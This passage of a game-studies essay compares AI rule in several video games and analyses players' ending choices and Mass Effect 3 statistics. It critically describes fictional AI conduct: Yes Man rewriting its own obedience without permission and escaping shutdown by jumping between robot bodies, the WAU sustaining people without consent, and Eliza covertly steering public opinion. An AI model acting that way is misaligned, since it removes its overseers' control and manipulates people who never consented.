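In the AI-governed endings of *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3*, the player gives permanent power to a ruler that has barely governed anything, and the game then ends. Four other games change part of this setup. The first has a ruler with a long record and offers a robot that follows any order as an alternative. The second shows what a machine's care does to people, the third lets the player be the machine, and the fourth has an AI that asks for nothing. The games also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it helps separate objections to machine rule in general from objections to Helios or the Catalyst.

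### A ruler with a record

*Fallout: New Vegas* (2010) takes place in 2281, two centuries after a nuclear war. The player character, the Courier, decides who will control Hoover Dam and the city of New Vegas. The candidates are the New California Republic (NCR), which is expanding into the region; Caesar's Legion, an army of slavers; Mr House, who already runs the Strip, the city's casino district; and the Courier, with the help of a robot called Yes Man.

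House is still human, but his brain is wired into his casino's computers. He owned a robotics company before the war and built the chamber that has kept him alive ever since. He talks to people through a screen and enforces his decisions with armed robots called Securitrons.

Players can examine how House has used his power. According to the Fallout Wiki, he predicted the war 12 years ahead. When the missiles came, his computers disarmed 59 warheads, his lasers destroyed nine more and the rest fell outside the city. He later recruited local tribes to run the casinos and negotiated a treaty with the New California Republic. The republic got the dam and an airport, while New Vegas kept its independence, its water and 5% of the dam's electricity. Tourists then made the Strip rich.

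Other parts of House's record are worse. He built a wall around the Strip and abandoned Freeside, the poor district outside it. He won control of an underground shelter by gambling, stripped out its technology and filled most of it with concrete. He also orders the Courier to wipe out the Brotherhood of Steel, an order that hoards advanced weapons. The released game has no way to talk him out of this, but a player-made modification on Nexus Mods adds one.

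A casino owner on the Strip might accept House on Raz's test of good results, but a sick man in Freeside would not. House's record also comes from a period when others could resist him. He bargained with the NCR because he was short of electricity and had lost the Platinum Chip, which holds an upgrade for his robots. If the Courier sides with him, the upgraded robots drive out both the NCR and the Legion. His record is good evidence of his competence, but much weaker evidence of how he will treat people once nobody can resist him.

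House argues against elections: "If you want to see the fate of democracies, look out the windows." But the ruins outside come from a war between the United States and China, which wasn't a democracy. Unlike *Deus Ex*, *Fallout: New Vegas* also lets the player choose an elected government, the New California Republic, so a player who picks House has turned down a republic. It isn't an attractive one, though. In PC Gamer's *Fallout* interview, lead writer John Gonzalez describes the republic's campaign as "basically doing a land grab".

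The Vault, an archived fan encyclopedia, reproduces the narration for each ending. Under House, the streets are "orderly, efficient, cold", and the Courier receives every luxury in his tower. If the Courier has a mixed reputation, the narrator adds that House will keep the city "stable, if not free, for generations". If the Courier has been cruel, House's generosity comes partly from fear. House's robots exterminate the Fiends, a gang of raiders who would otherwise keep attacking the outskirts.

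Until the final battle, the Courier can open House's chamber and kill him. This is a poor substitute for accountability, because the people of Freeside have no such chance to remove him. House says nobody but the Courier has entered his tower in more than 200 years.

### A robot that always agrees

Yes Man began as one of House's Securitrons. Benny, a casino boss who wanted to overthrow House, got hold of it and had a scientist reprogram it to obey anyone's orders. When the Courier finds the robot, it cheerfully explains Benny's plan and offers to carry it out for the Courier instead. The Courier must kill House, install Yes Man in House's computers and use the Securitrons to take the city. The Vault's *Yes Man* quotes the robot as saying, "I'm going to help you accomplish so much, whether I want to or not!"

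This removes one objection to Helios, since the machine has no program of its own to impose. But the residents gain very little, because they get the same robots under a different commander and still have no vote. If the Courier has behaved well, the narrator announces "a truly free New Vegas", but the city is free only of House, the NCR and the Legion. If there is a robot army to keep order, the trouble ends quickly and few people die; otherwise, anarchy follows. Either way, the charity that runs a clinic in Freeside can face more violence than before independence and more patients than it can handle.

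Because Yes Man obeys everyone, it is also easy to steal from Benny. After the last battle, it announces that it has found code in House's files that it will use to become "a little more assertive". According to The Vault, this means that it will now obey only the Courier. Kotaku's *Cut Fallout* article points out that the game ends before players can check, and that Yes Man may have stopped obeying the Courier too. In dialogue that modders recovered from an unfinished version of the game, Yes Man swears at a Courier who objects to the change. The developers cut those lines, so they don't settle whether it still obeys the Courier in the finished game.

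Even on the benign reading, Yes Man tells the Courier about the change without asking permission, and the Courier can't shut it down, because it moves to another Securitron whenever someone destroys its body. Restricting whose orders it follows would protect it from thieves, but if the machine chooses whom to obey, it makes the city's most important political decision.

Josh Sawyer, the project's director, required that players be able to finish the story even if they killed everyone they met, so Gonzalez wrote Yes Man, a helper whom nobody could kill. Some players therefore end up with Yes Man because they have made enemies of everyone else. Gonzalez told PC Gamer that the questline may have been a mistake, since it "lets you get through the game without getting your hands dirty". Players can keep their independence and avoid choosing between flawed governments. They may still do harm, though,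 because Yes Man usually advises them to kill everyone in the region's tribes.

### Keeping people alive

Unlike House and Yes Man, the AI in *SOMA* (2015) interferes with people's bodies. A comet has destroyed almost all life on the Earth's surface, and nearly everyone in a chain of undersea stations has died since. The AI, called the WAU, runs throughout the stations and preserves what is left of the crew. The player controls Simon, a copy of a 21st-century man's mind in a body made from a corpse and machinery. Simon wants to launch the Ark, a virtual world containing copies of the crew's minds, into space. On the way, a technician named Ross urges him to destroy the WAU.

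The WAU decides who goes on living and in what condition, though it issues no laws and never asks for power. The player sees much of its work before judging it. Simon finds a woman named Amy Azzaro attached to a wall, breathing with lungs that the WAU made for her. She is conscious but can't move, and he can leave her there or disconnect her, which kills her. When a monster catches Simon, it plugs him into a wall, where the WAU builds him a dank, unfinished virtual world from his memories.

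Before SOMA's release, its developer, Frictional Games, wrote on PlayStation Blog about the difficulty of controlling AI (*The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA*, 2015). It gave the example of a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clips because it values nothing else, and warned that the sanctity of life might mean nothing to an AI.

The WAU is a more awkward case because it seems to value little except life. If a family asked a doctor to do everything possible for their grandmother, the doctor could follow their instructions by keeping her conscious but immobile and fixed to a wall for good, and the family would be appalled. Helios's directive is just as open to interpretation.

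The critic Grace Benfell is more sympathetic to the WAU. In Bullet Points Monthly's *A Difference in the End* (2024), she argues that it has much the same goal as Simon, since the Ark is also an attempt to give people some way of living on. The WAU doesn't horrify her, and she calls it "simply something new". The goals are similar, but the crew could at least form a view about the Ark. Some believed in it so strongly that they killed themselves, expecting to continue aboard, though they may have been terribly mistaken. The WAU gave Amy new lungs without asking her.

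Simon has no more authority than the WAU to decide for these people. Of those he can kill, only Sarah, apparently the last living human, clearly says that she wants to die, and she asks him to turn off her life support. He has to guess what the others want, and destroying the WAU means guessing for everyone it sustains. He can't reverse that decision, whereas if he leaves the WAU running, somebody might conceivably stop it later.

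As Benfell points out, SOMA doesn't track whom players kill or spare, and it has no alternate endings based on who lives or dies. Players of Mass Effect 3 can gather ships to unlock the Synthesis ending, but the choice SOMA's players make about the WAU doesn't unlock a better result, and they never learn whether they were right.

### Playing the benevolent machine

In the strategy game *Stellaris*, the player runs a space empire. Its 2017 expansion, *Synthetic Dawn*, added empires of machines that have supplanted their creators. The gentlest are the Rogue Servitors, which Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #80* describes as robots built by a species to make its life easier, which eventually took full control of its civilisation. The player is the single networked intelligence that controls all the robots.

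The creators still live in the empire as "Bio-Trophies", under a policy called Mandatory Pampering. If the player conquers another species, its people can join them "whether they like it or not", Len Hafer writes in PC Gamer's *Stellaris Synthetic Dawn lets you play as Skynet, the Borg*.

Players can run this government, but the machines took over before play begins, so nobody in the game ever has to decide whether to accept it. Hafer asked the game's director, Martin Anward, whether an ordinary empire could peacefully hand itself over to its machines. Anward said there was no mechanic for it, though it might be cool to have one in future.

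The rules do give the player reasons to look after people. According to GameSkinny's *Stellaris Guide*, at launch an empire got a 10% boost to production and 0.5 points of influence a month for every full 10% of its population who were Bio-Trophies, up to 40%. Empires spend influence on expansion and diplomacy. But each Bio-Trophy used three units of consumer goods a month.

Suppose an empire has 100 units of population. Each unit of machines makes one unit of goods before the bonus, and Bio-Trophies make none:

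| Bio-Trophies | Machines | Bonus | Goods produced | Influence per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 96 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | 84 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 40% | 70 | 2 |

In this simplified case, keeping people never increases production, and it also uses consumer goods. In return, the empire gains influence and Unity, a resource that Bio-Trophies generate in sanctuaries and that is used to adopt social traditions. Above 40%, the empire would lose production without gaining more influence.

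None of this requires the player to find out what the Bio-Trophies want. Paradox notes that machine empires don't have to deal with factions or happiness, which can cause an ordinary empire considerable trouble. The player benefits from each Bio-Trophy and doesn't let any of them leave, so has little reason to ask. Players may mean well, but they also learn that it is convenient to rule people who can't complain.

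Later updates changed the numbers. In a forum thread titled *Rogue servitors giganerfed into unplayable levels or a bug*, a player adopts a policy under which maintenance robots produce Unity, and the empire's monthly total rises from 24 to over 350. The robots were now producing far more Unity than the Bio-Trophies they looked after.

One player, corsairmarks, tried to give the organic population some power with a modification called *Special Leadership Privileges for Battle Thralls & Bio-Trophies*, which lets Bio-Trophies govern planets and command fleets. The modder also looked into seating them on the ruling council but left it to the machine, partly because the game's interface had no proper place for them.

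### An AI that asks for nothing

In *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), an AI presents the player's final choices, but rule by that AI is not one of them. Eliza Cassan appears to be a celebrity newsreader, but the player character, Adam Jensen, discovers midway through the story that she is an AI built to manipulate public opinion. At the end, after a signal has driven people with mechanical implants mad all over the world, Eliza contacts Jensen in the installation that sent it and explains how he can respond.

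Munkittrick (2011), in *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, describes Jensen's four options. Jensen can expose the conspiracy behind the disaster, which would cripple the development of implants. He can promote implants without restraint, or hide the conspiracy and support strict controls. He can also destroy the installation, which kills him and everyone else aboard and, according to GameBanshee's *Panchaea Hyron Core* walkthrough, leaves the world to find its own answers.

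Eliza gives information and leaves the decision to Jensen, so she seems to avoid Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. She also points out the self-destruct option, which would leave the public without an official story. But the other three options depend on her telling the world the version of events that Jensen picks. Jensen can ignore her advice, but her audience doesn't know that it is being advised or that the newsreader is a machine. An AI in this position can have enormous influence over a society without holding office, and people who don't know about that influence can't consent to it or take it away.

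Jensen finds good reasons for whichever ending the player has picked in his closing speeches, according to the TV Tropes summary. Players can hear all four speeches by saving after Eliza speaks, as Gamepressure's *Deus Ex Human Revolution* guide recommends.

The choice had very little effect on the world of the game. Mary DeMarle, the lead writer, says in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex writer* interview that the 2016 sequel doesn't make any one ending canon. Only Jensen, Eliza and the player know what Jensen decided, and by the time anyone was ready to listen, rumours and false reports were competing with the message. DeMarle wanted to respect everybody's choice, but this is also a plausible limit on Eliza's power, since even a machine that controls the news may struggle to make a frightened public believe one story.

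### The offers side by side

The table compares these games with the three endings from the earlier games. *New Vegas* has two rows because House and Yes Man are competing options.

| Offer | Who rules | Track record | Consent | Reversibility | Human share in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr House | A human on life support, through robots | Long and mixed: saved the city, abandoned Freeside | Residents have no vote | The Courier can kill him before the final battle | House holds all of it |
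| Yes Man | The Courier, through an obedient AI | Brief: obeys anyone who gives it orders | Residents have no vote | Doubtful once it reprograms itself | The Courier holds all of it, at least at first |
| The WAU | No government, but the AI controls people's bodies | Visible throughout the stations | It asks nobody | Simon can destroy it, but can't restore it | None |
| Rogue Servitors | A networked machine, played by the player | Whatever the player has done so far | The takeover precedes the game; conquered people get no choice | Bio-Trophies have no means of ending it | None, unless the player installs a modification |
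| Eliza Cassan | No new ruler, but an AI shapes opinion | A career of manipulating the news | The public doesn't know about her | Rumours soon drown out the message | Jensen chooses; people still hold office |
| Helios | Denton and an AI as one agent | A few orders in Hong Kong | Only Denton agrees | No known way | Whatever survives of Denton |
| Control | A mind with Shepard's memories | Shepard's conduct, but none as a ruler | Only Shepard agrees | Perhaps a second Crucible | Whatever survives of Shepard |
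| Synthesis | Nobody new | An earlier attempt failed | Only Shepard agrees | No known way | People still govern, in altered bodies |

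## What players chose: the figures

Of the games discussed so far, *Mass Effect 3* seems to be the only one whose developer has published how often players chose each ending. The figures cover the Legendary Edition, the 2021 remaster, and presumably come from telemetry, the play data that a game sends to its developer. BioWare released them on 7 November 2021, its annual day for celebrating the series. BioWare's *Happy N7 Day 2021!* (2021) presents them as an image, and Dygas (2021), in *Player Choices in Mass Effect*, lists all four shares:

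| Ending | Share |
|---|---|
| Destroy | 45% |
| Synthesis | 30% |
| Control | 17% |
| Refuse | 8% |

Destroy was the most popular ending, but players chose other endings more than half the time. Push Square was slightly wrong to report that most players had picked the "red" ending, as fans call Destroy.

### Where Synthesis belongs

Control and Synthesis total 47%, against 45% for Destroy. The gap is too large to come from rounding, because Destroy could be at most 45.5% and the other two add up to at least 46%.

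The 8% who refused took none of the Catalyst's solutions. Leaving them out and dividing the other shares by 92 gives about 49% for Destroy, 33% for Synthesis and 18% for Control. These shares can be grouped in several ways:

| What the player did | Endings counted | Share of all four | Share without Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the Reapers and other synthetics | Destroy | 45% | 49% |
| Declined any union with machines | Destroy, Refuse | 53% | 49% |
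| Accepted some union with machines | Control, Synthesis | 47% | 51% |
| Put a ruler in charge | Control | 17% | 18% |
| Put no new ruler in charge | Destroy, Synthesis, Refuse | 83% | 82% |

Whether most players rejected the machines depends on how Refuse is counted. Adding it to Destroy means 53% rejected them, while leaving it out means 51% accepted a union with them. Both calculations treat Synthesis as a vote for the machines. If Synthesis counts as a vote against them, because it makes nobody the ruler, the share who rejected the machines rises to 83%.

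Refuse is also hard to classify, because players reject the Catalyst's offer but the Reapers then win the war. Since the Extended Cut, shooting at the Catalyst has triggered this ending too, so some of the 8% may have fired out of frustration or curiosity without meaning to let the harvest continue.

People who chose Synthesis trusted the machines a great deal, since they followed the Catalyst's own recommendation and left the Reapers armed, but they didn't vote for a machine government. If 17 of 100 employees voting on a takeover bid wanted the bidder's chief executive to run their firm, and 30 wanted the two firms to merge as equals, it would be misleading to say that 47 wanted the chief executive. Control is the only one of the four endings that is AI-governed in the strict sense, and it got about one choice in six.

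That figure depends on which other endings were available, though. BioWare counted only the endings players picked, not their second choices. If the game had no Synthesis ending and everyone who chose it moved to Control, Control would beat Destroy by 47% to 45%. If they all moved to Destroy, Control would lose by 17% to 75%. Either result fits the published figures, so we can't tell from them how many players would prefer a machine ruler to destroying the machines.

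### Players who had saved the geth

BioWare had released an earlier set of figures in July 2021. These left out the endings, as a player pointed out in a forum thread started by EA_Mako, a community manager at BioWare's owner, Electronic Arts. They did cover the war between the geth and the quarians. According to Kotaku Australia, 80% of players made peace between them, 11% sided with the geth and 8% with the quarians.

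These figures make it harder to read Destroy as a vote against machines in general. About 91% of players left that war with the geth alive, so at most about 9% reached the finale without them. Even if all of that 9% were among the 45% who chose Destroy, the other 36% must have killed living geth. At least four out of five players who chose Destroy would then have wiped out a machine people they had earlier spared.

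This calculation assumes that both sets of figures describe the same players, which is only roughly true. The July figures came out more than three months before the others and probably included people who never finished the game. Still, the true share would have to be far above 9% to change the conclusion much. Many players evidently let the geth live and later chose to kill them, whatever their reasons.

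Players of the original game had treated the geth differently. In BioWare's 2013 figures, reported in Petitte's *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*, 37% saved the geth, 27% saved the quarians and only 36% saved both. Making peace depends on decisions in the earlier games, and many of the original players hadn't made any, so the change by 2021 isn't good evidence that people had become much fonder of machines. The Escapist notes that 64% of the original players never met Wrex, a krogan who appears in the third game only if the player imports a save in which he survived, and suggests that most of them hadn't imported one.

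By 2021, players also had nine years of guides. TheGamer's *Looking Up Mass Effect Choices On Google Is Cheating* describes this as an inherent flaw in remastering a game about choices. CBR also suspects that players now knew what they wanted and exactly how to get it. If so, many of them probably knew the endings too. A player who knows that the Reapers will obey Shepard takes no risk by picking Control, so the 17% may include people who would otherwise have avoided that ending.

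BioWare doesn't seem to have published figures for the endings people chose in 2012, when fewer of them knew what would happen. Its 2013 statistics, shown at PAX East, a games convention in Boston, included neither the endings nor the completion rate, according to Lowdown Blog's *The Geth are More Popular Than the Quarians* (2013). Without the 2012 figures, nobody outside the company can compare them with the 2021 endings or tell whether the Extended Cut made Control or Synthesis more attractive.

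### Players, playthroughs and reloads

BioWare didn't say in its post how many players its percentages were based on. With 1,000 players, chance could easily move each share by about three points in either direction, enough to change whether Destroy or the combined 47% was larger. With 100,000, chance would move each share by only about 0.3 points. BioWare probably had far more than 1,000 players, so how it counted them matters more than chance.

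A share of players isn't the same as a share of playthroughs. AIPT's *Bioware celebrates Mass Effect's N7 Day* (2021) mixes the two, reporting that 45% of players chose Destroy and 8% of playthroughs ended in Refuse. Kotaku Australia complained that BioWare, in its July figures, hadn't separated newcomers from veterans or explained whether one account could contribute several playthroughs. James Davenport likewise wrote in PC Gamer that there was no way to know how many players were on their first run or their fifteenth.

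The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people finish the game once, 60 of them finish it a second time, and BioWare counts all 160 endings:

| Invented example | Destroy | Synthesis | Control | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, first playthrough | 60 | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| Case A, second playthrough | 12 | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| Case B, first playthrough | 36 | 40 | 18 | 6 |
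| Case B, second playthrough | 36 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Total in either case | 72 | 48 | 27 | 13 |
| Share of 160 endings | 45% | 30% | 17% | 8% |

Both cases produce the published percentages. In case A, 60% of players choose Destroy the first time, and many then go back to see the alternatives. In case B, Synthesis is the most popular first choice, and half of the choices for Destroy come from players on their second visit. Control gets 11% of first-playthrough choices in one case and 18% in the other.

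Some players choose the same ending when they replay a game. One commenter on Push Square's article chose Synthesis in both the original game and the remaster because anything else would have felt wrong. If all players repeated their choices, replays would give more weight to the most devoted fans without changing anyone's answer.

Reloading a save could distort the count in a similar way and takes much less time. EA_Mako jokes in the forum thread about saving before a scene in which Shepard can punch a reporter, to enjoy the punch before moving on. A player could do the same before the final choice and see all four endings in an evening. BioWare hasn't explained which of them would count.

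The percentages add up to exactly 100%, so BioWare can't have reported the share of players who had ever seen each ending. Someone who had seen all four would count towards all four percentages, and the total would normally exceed 100%. BioWare may have counted every playthrough, or it may have counted one ending per player, perhaps the first or the latest. A count of first endings would be the most useful here, because players may choose later endings just to see the remaining cutscenes.

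BioWare also seems to have used different groups for different percentages. Dygas reports that 65% of players carried a save from one game into the next. Yet 80% made peace between the geth and the quarians, which depends on decisions that a newcomer to the third game can't have made. Perhaps the 65% covers everyone who started a game and the 80% covers only those who reached the end of the geth war. Combining the two figures is therefore unreliable, as is assuming that either describes the same people as the ending shares.

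### Who had a choice

The published shares also combine players who had every option with players who hadn't gathered enough military strength to unlock Synthesis. If 10% of players couldn't choose Synthesis, the 30% who chose it would be a third of those who could.

Indirect evidence suggests that most players could choose from all the endings. Online stores award achievements, which are badges for doing particular things in a game, and publish the percentage of players who have each one. According to the Epic Games Store's *Mass Effect Legendary Edition* page, 22% of its players have finished *Mass Effect 3*, and 21% have an achievement for bringing most of the available war assets to the final battle. Nearly everyone who finished therefore seems to have been well prepared at least once.

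But this achievement doesn't correspond exactly to the threshold for Synthesis, and players may have earned it on a later attempt. Epic's figures also leave out console players and people who bought the game from other PC stores. The remaster has no separate achievement for each ending, so Epic's data can't be used to check BioWare's shares.

The same page shows that few players reach the Catalyst. On Epic, 92% of players completed the first game's opening mission, but only 41% finished that game and 30% finished the second. About 34% started the third, and roughly two-thirds of those finished it. The people who chose an ending had probably spent dozens of hours playing as Shepard and enjoyed it enough to continue. Players who disliked the story, or never came to like its talking machines, had mostly quit long before.

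The original release had a similar problem. Fernando Melo, BioWare's online development director, said in August 2012 that 42% of players had completed *Mass Effect 3* (IBTimes UK, *Mass Effect 3 Endings Completed by Only 42% of Players, Says BioWare*). The rate was well below the 56% for *Mass Effect 2* but slightly above the 40% for the first game, so it doesn't prove that the controversial endings drove people away.

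Some of the 58% who did not finish the game had views about its endings. IBTimes UK quotes a player who reached the Catalyst, tried to kill it, failed the mission and then watched the endings on YouTube. A count of completed games leaves this player out, even though trying to kill the Catalyst suggests a firm rejection of its offer.

### Deus Ex

Ion Storm doesn't appear to have published figures for the three endings of *Deus Ex*, and there doesn't seem to be a large poll of players either. The game came out in 2000, before single-player games routinely sent gameplay data to their developers.

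PC Gamer came closest to a poll before the 2011 prequel appeared, with a feature in which colleagues named their preferred endings. John Walker chose Tong's blackout, Tony Ellis chose the Illuminati and Tom Francis merged with Helios. Tim Edwards picked a hidden dance party unlocked with a cheat code. Each of the three real endings got one vote, so the feature doesn't show which was most popular.

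The magazine also asked readers to post their own choices and reasons, but the article includes no tally of the replies. Even a careful tally would have been hard to interpret, because readers chose whether to reply. Someone who has spent years thinking about Helios is more likely to comment than someone who picked an ending at random, so a tally would probably overrepresent enthusiasts. Collecting more replies in the same way wouldn't fix this.

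### New Vegas

*Fallout: New Vegas* does have an achievement for each of its four endings. The Epic Games Store gives these rates for the final quests:

| Final quest | Who wins | Players with the achievement |
|---|---|---|
| No Gods, No Masters | The Courier, with Yes Man | 2% |
| All or Nothing | Mr House | 1% |
| Eureka! | The New California Republic | 1% |
| Veni, Vidi, Vici | Caesar's Legion | 0.5% |

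The rates are tiny because Epic calculates them from everyone who has played its version of the game, and only 44% of those players completed even the opening quest. Some people who played for a long time haven't finished either. About 5% have reached level 30, but at most 4.5% have seen an ending.

Unlike BioWare's shares, these percentages can overlap. Players keep their achievements, so someone who reloads an old save and fights the last battle for each side in turn will count towards all four. Out of 1,000 players, 20 would have the independent ending, 10 would have House's, 10 the republic's and 5 the Legion's. That could be as many as 45 people with one ending each, or as few as 20 if everyone who finished with House, the republic or the Legion also finished with Yes Man. The rates don't show which ending a player who saw several chose first or liked best.

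Yes Man's ending appears to be the most common, though that caution applies. This is weak evidence that players want a machine to govern them, because the Courier stays in charge and some players had no other side left to join.

The comparison between House and the republic is more interesting, because House is a ruler wired to computers and the republic is an elected government. Both have 1%, so some players evidently chose House despite the elected alternative. But Epic's figures are too coarse to show that the two are equally popular. Since 1% could be anything from just under 1% to almost 1.5%, either could have about 50% more players than the other.

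## Why players choose as they do

Someone who merges with Helios may want a machine to run the world, or may just dislike the two men with the rival offers, and percentages don't show which. A few players have explained their choices in print or on forums. Researchers have studied how people make moral decisions in games, but hardly any of that work deals directly with AI-governed endings.

### Three colleagues and a change of mind

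The three writers who picked real endings for *Deus Ex* in PC Gamer gave very different reasons. Tom Francis thought a dictator could go wrong only through stupidity or evil. "Helios isn't stupid and I'm not evil," he wrote, and he accepted the risk that Helios was evil and might overpower him. He thought Helios wanted something but didn't know what, so it needed a person to tell good from bad, and that he would do this better than Everett or Page.

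Estlund's expert/boss objection applies even to a ruler who is neither stupid nor evil, but someone who expects to be the boss can easily overlook it.

Tony Ellis chose the Illuminati for a political reason. He wanted "human beings to control human destiny", however flawed they were, and preferred even a secret committee to a machine. He quoted Orson Welles's line that Italy under the Borgias had terror and the Renaissance, while centuries of Swiss peace produced the cuckoo clock. But under Everett, a few people would control everyone else's destiny, so Ellis's argument is stronger against Helios than for the Illuminati.

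John Walker chose Tong's blackout. He saw the game as an attack on capitalism and the gap between rich and poor, and thought that wiping out communications technology was the only way to restore equality.

Walker later changed his mind. At the end of his 2015 Rock Paper Shotgun series about replaying the game, he merged with Helios because "it felt right". He remembered choosing Tong at 22 but was no longer sure why, since cutting off communication would condemn billions to misery and death. He ruled out Everett because Everett had lied to the old man he kept frozen in his house.

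Walker argued for Helios in Rock Paper Shotgun by saying that a truly benevolent dictatorship would be the fairest government but is impossible, and that "since this is fantasy" he would let it work. This assumes that Helios would be benevolent, which is what its critics doubt, so it doesn't answer them. His second choice shows that he had come to take the harm the blackout would do more seriously, but it doesn't show that he had become more willing to live under a machine.

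### Answers from a forum

A handful of players compared their decisions in *Choice*, a thread on the games database MobyGames (St. Martyne, 2008). They are too few, and too keen on the game, to represent anyone else, but they show how mixed people's reasons can be.

Some players gave political reasons. St. Martyne sided with Tong, believing that people must be free to make their own mistakes and expecting a society run by a perfect AI to stagnate. A player called Donatello found Helios persuasive and thought that a dark age would only start the same history again.

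Other players favored Tong's ending for reasons that had little to do with the merits of the plans, though a tally would count their choices as votes for small government. Unicorn Lynx hated Tong's idea but chose him because he "just found him nicer than the other guys". Slug Camargo played all three endings from one saved game and was surprised by how convincing Helios was, but liked Tong's ending best, partly because Tong's last message was so moving. A player called worldwideweird enjoyed freeing Denton from all the voices in his head.

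In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, the game's director admits that the final choice was "kind of lame" because it resembled picking a door in the story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* But he was delighted that people still argued about whether free will in a dark age was better than peace without free will. He also recalls meeting two players, one of whom called the game right-wing propaganda and the other left-wing. Spector thought both were right, given how they had played. If so, the game may bring out political views that players already hold, at least in those who take its politics seriously.

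### Trusting oneself

Some players pictured themselves in Denton's place when they considered the merger. Francis trusted it because he would be part of it. Another player in the MobyGames thread, vedder, had tried every ending and liked becoming "a benevolent dictator type of being". Even worldwideweird, who rejected Helios, first said that the merger felt too self-important, and only then asked for whom the dictator would be benevolent.

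That is a natural way to play, because the new ruler's values come from the player, who already approves of them. New rulers usually have to earn people's trust.

The reasoning fails when someone else is playing. Suppose Helios had offered to merge with one person from PC Gamer's office. Francis could say that he isn't evil, but so could Ellis and Walker, and each would give Helios a different idea of a good society, which the other two would have to live under.

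A player who chooses Helios or Control for this reason has shown a willingness to rule, or confidence in ruling well. The choice doesn't show that they would accept somebody else's rule, since few people who would trust themselves with absolute power would trust a random stranger with it.

### Motives that have little to do with government

Saving particular characters can matter more to players than how the galaxy is governed. A contributor to the gaming blog NYMG, writing after the original release of *Mass Effect 3*, rejected Destroy after fighting for the geth and seeing them become fully aware. Synthesis also appealed to this player because EDI survived, along with her romance with the ship's pilot. If Destroy had spared EDI and the geth, the player would have had much less reason to avoid it.

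Some players choose Destroy because its ending briefly hints that Shepard may survive. Newcomers have little reason to expect this, since the Catalyst remarks that she is partly synthetic. The motive therefore applies mainly to people who have finished the game before or read a guide.

Windows Central describes another reason to pick Destroy, a fan theory that the whole ending is a test inside Shepard's mind. According to the theory, a Reaper is trying to take her over, and only a player who chooses Destroy resists it. A player who picks Destroy for this reason isn't deciding whether machines should rule or live, because they believe the offer exists only in Shepard's head.

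Players may choose an ending as a reward for the work of unlocking it. Synthesis, for example, requires the strongest forces, which can take hours to gather. *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?* (2023) argues that moral decisions in games are largely about locking and unlocking content. Some players never unlock Synthesis. The game scholar Juul (2012), in *Really liked the Mass Effect 3 Ending*, listed it with the remark "I didn't get this one". He may have meant that he hadn't seen it or that he hadn't understood it, and neither would mean he rejected it.

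Curiosity needs no preference at all, and it is enough for players who reload to see every ending, as Slug Camargo did.

Players may also choose the ending that suits their character. St. Martyne preferred Tong's plan but thought that merging with Helios made more sense for Denton and the story. The NYMG contributor avoided Control because it was the Illusive Man's goal, and a Shepard who had opposed him throughout the series would be unlikely to adopt it at the last minute. Similarly, someone playing a ruthless Shepard may choose Control without approving of it.

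Players who avoid violence have a reason to prefer Helios. Game Developer's *What makes for a great game ending?* (2017) points out that the union with the AI is nonviolent, and that a player could conceivably reach it without directly harming anyone. Everett's ending requires Page's death and Tong's requires an explosion. Someone who has avoided killing throughout the game could merge with Helios just to remain nonviolent.

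### How the games present the options

In *Deus Ex* the player has to carry out the choice. *Immersive Sims and Moral Gameplay* (2023) analyses an earlier scene, in which a fellow agent tells Denton to execute an unarmed prisoner. No button appears for killing either of them, so a player who wants to obey, or to stop the agent, has to draw a weapon and fire. The essay argues that this makes players feel responsible for their actions. It also distinguishes reflective players, who treat a moral problem as a moral problem, from reactive ones, who look for the best result in the game. In the long final level, a reflective player may think harder about Helios while undoing its restraints, but a reactive player who is short of ammunition may take whichever route has the fewest guards.

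In *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst describes Destroy first, then Control, and finally Synthesis, which it recommends as the answer to the problems with the other two. The beam for Synthesis is straight ahead of Shepard, with the controls for the others on either side. The NYMG contributor was "sold" as soon as the Catalyst spoke of new DNA and the final evolution of life. A player like this may have chosen a hopeful description over two bleak ones, without deciding whether anyone should change every body in the galaxy.

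Uncanny Magazine notes that the game colours Destroy red, Control blue and Synthesis green. Throughout the series, blue has stood for Paragon conduct and red for Renegade, so players used to picking blue may have assumed Control was the virtuous option. But while the Catalyst speaks, the game shows the Illusive Man taking Control and Anderson, Shepard's mentor, carrying out Destroy, which suggests the opposite. These cues may settle the choice for some players but cancel out for others.

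The original cutscenes did little to help players tell the options apart afterwards. Game Developer argues that players don't much care whether a friend dies by fire, ice or suffocation, because the friend is lost in any case, and that the similar explosions in *Mass Effect 3* emphasised this sameness. A player who cared mainly about the crew could have chosen almost at random.

### What researchers have found

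Several researchers have used moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into areas such as preventing harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. In *A massively moral game*, Boyan, Grizzard and Bowman (2015) asked 138 people in an online survey how much weight they gave these concerns and whether they had followed the Paragon or the Renegade path on their first time through *Mass Effect*. Concern about harm was the only one that predicted which path they had followed.

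If the same holds for the endings, a player's choice would depend more on who gets hurt than on who has authority. That would fit the players who avoid Destroy to spare the geth. But the survey asked about conduct over the whole series, not the endings, and relied on people's memories. With a sample of only 138, it would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 between concern about authority and the path about one time in three. And since *Mass Effect*'s paths mostly contrast kindness with ruthlessness, other moral concerns have little chance to show up.

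Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, recorded players' decisions during play instead of asking players to recall them later. The 75 participants filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations and then played the first act of *Fallout 3*. Most treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people, and their questionnaire answers helped to predict their decisions. Those who behaved badly felt more guilt but enjoyed the game just as much.

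This makes it plausible that players treat an offer from Helios or the Catalyst as a serious moral question. It also suggests that enjoying an ending is weak evidence that a player approves of it, because someone can feel guilty about the geth and still enjoy the ending.

In Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver adds that the people who behaved immorally tended to be experienced players, who made whatever decisions would strengthen their character. Anyone who reaches the Catalyst has had plenty of practice, but the final choice comes when there are no more battles to win. A player who has robbed people all game for better equipment no longer gains anything by choosing strategically, and may go back to asking what is right.

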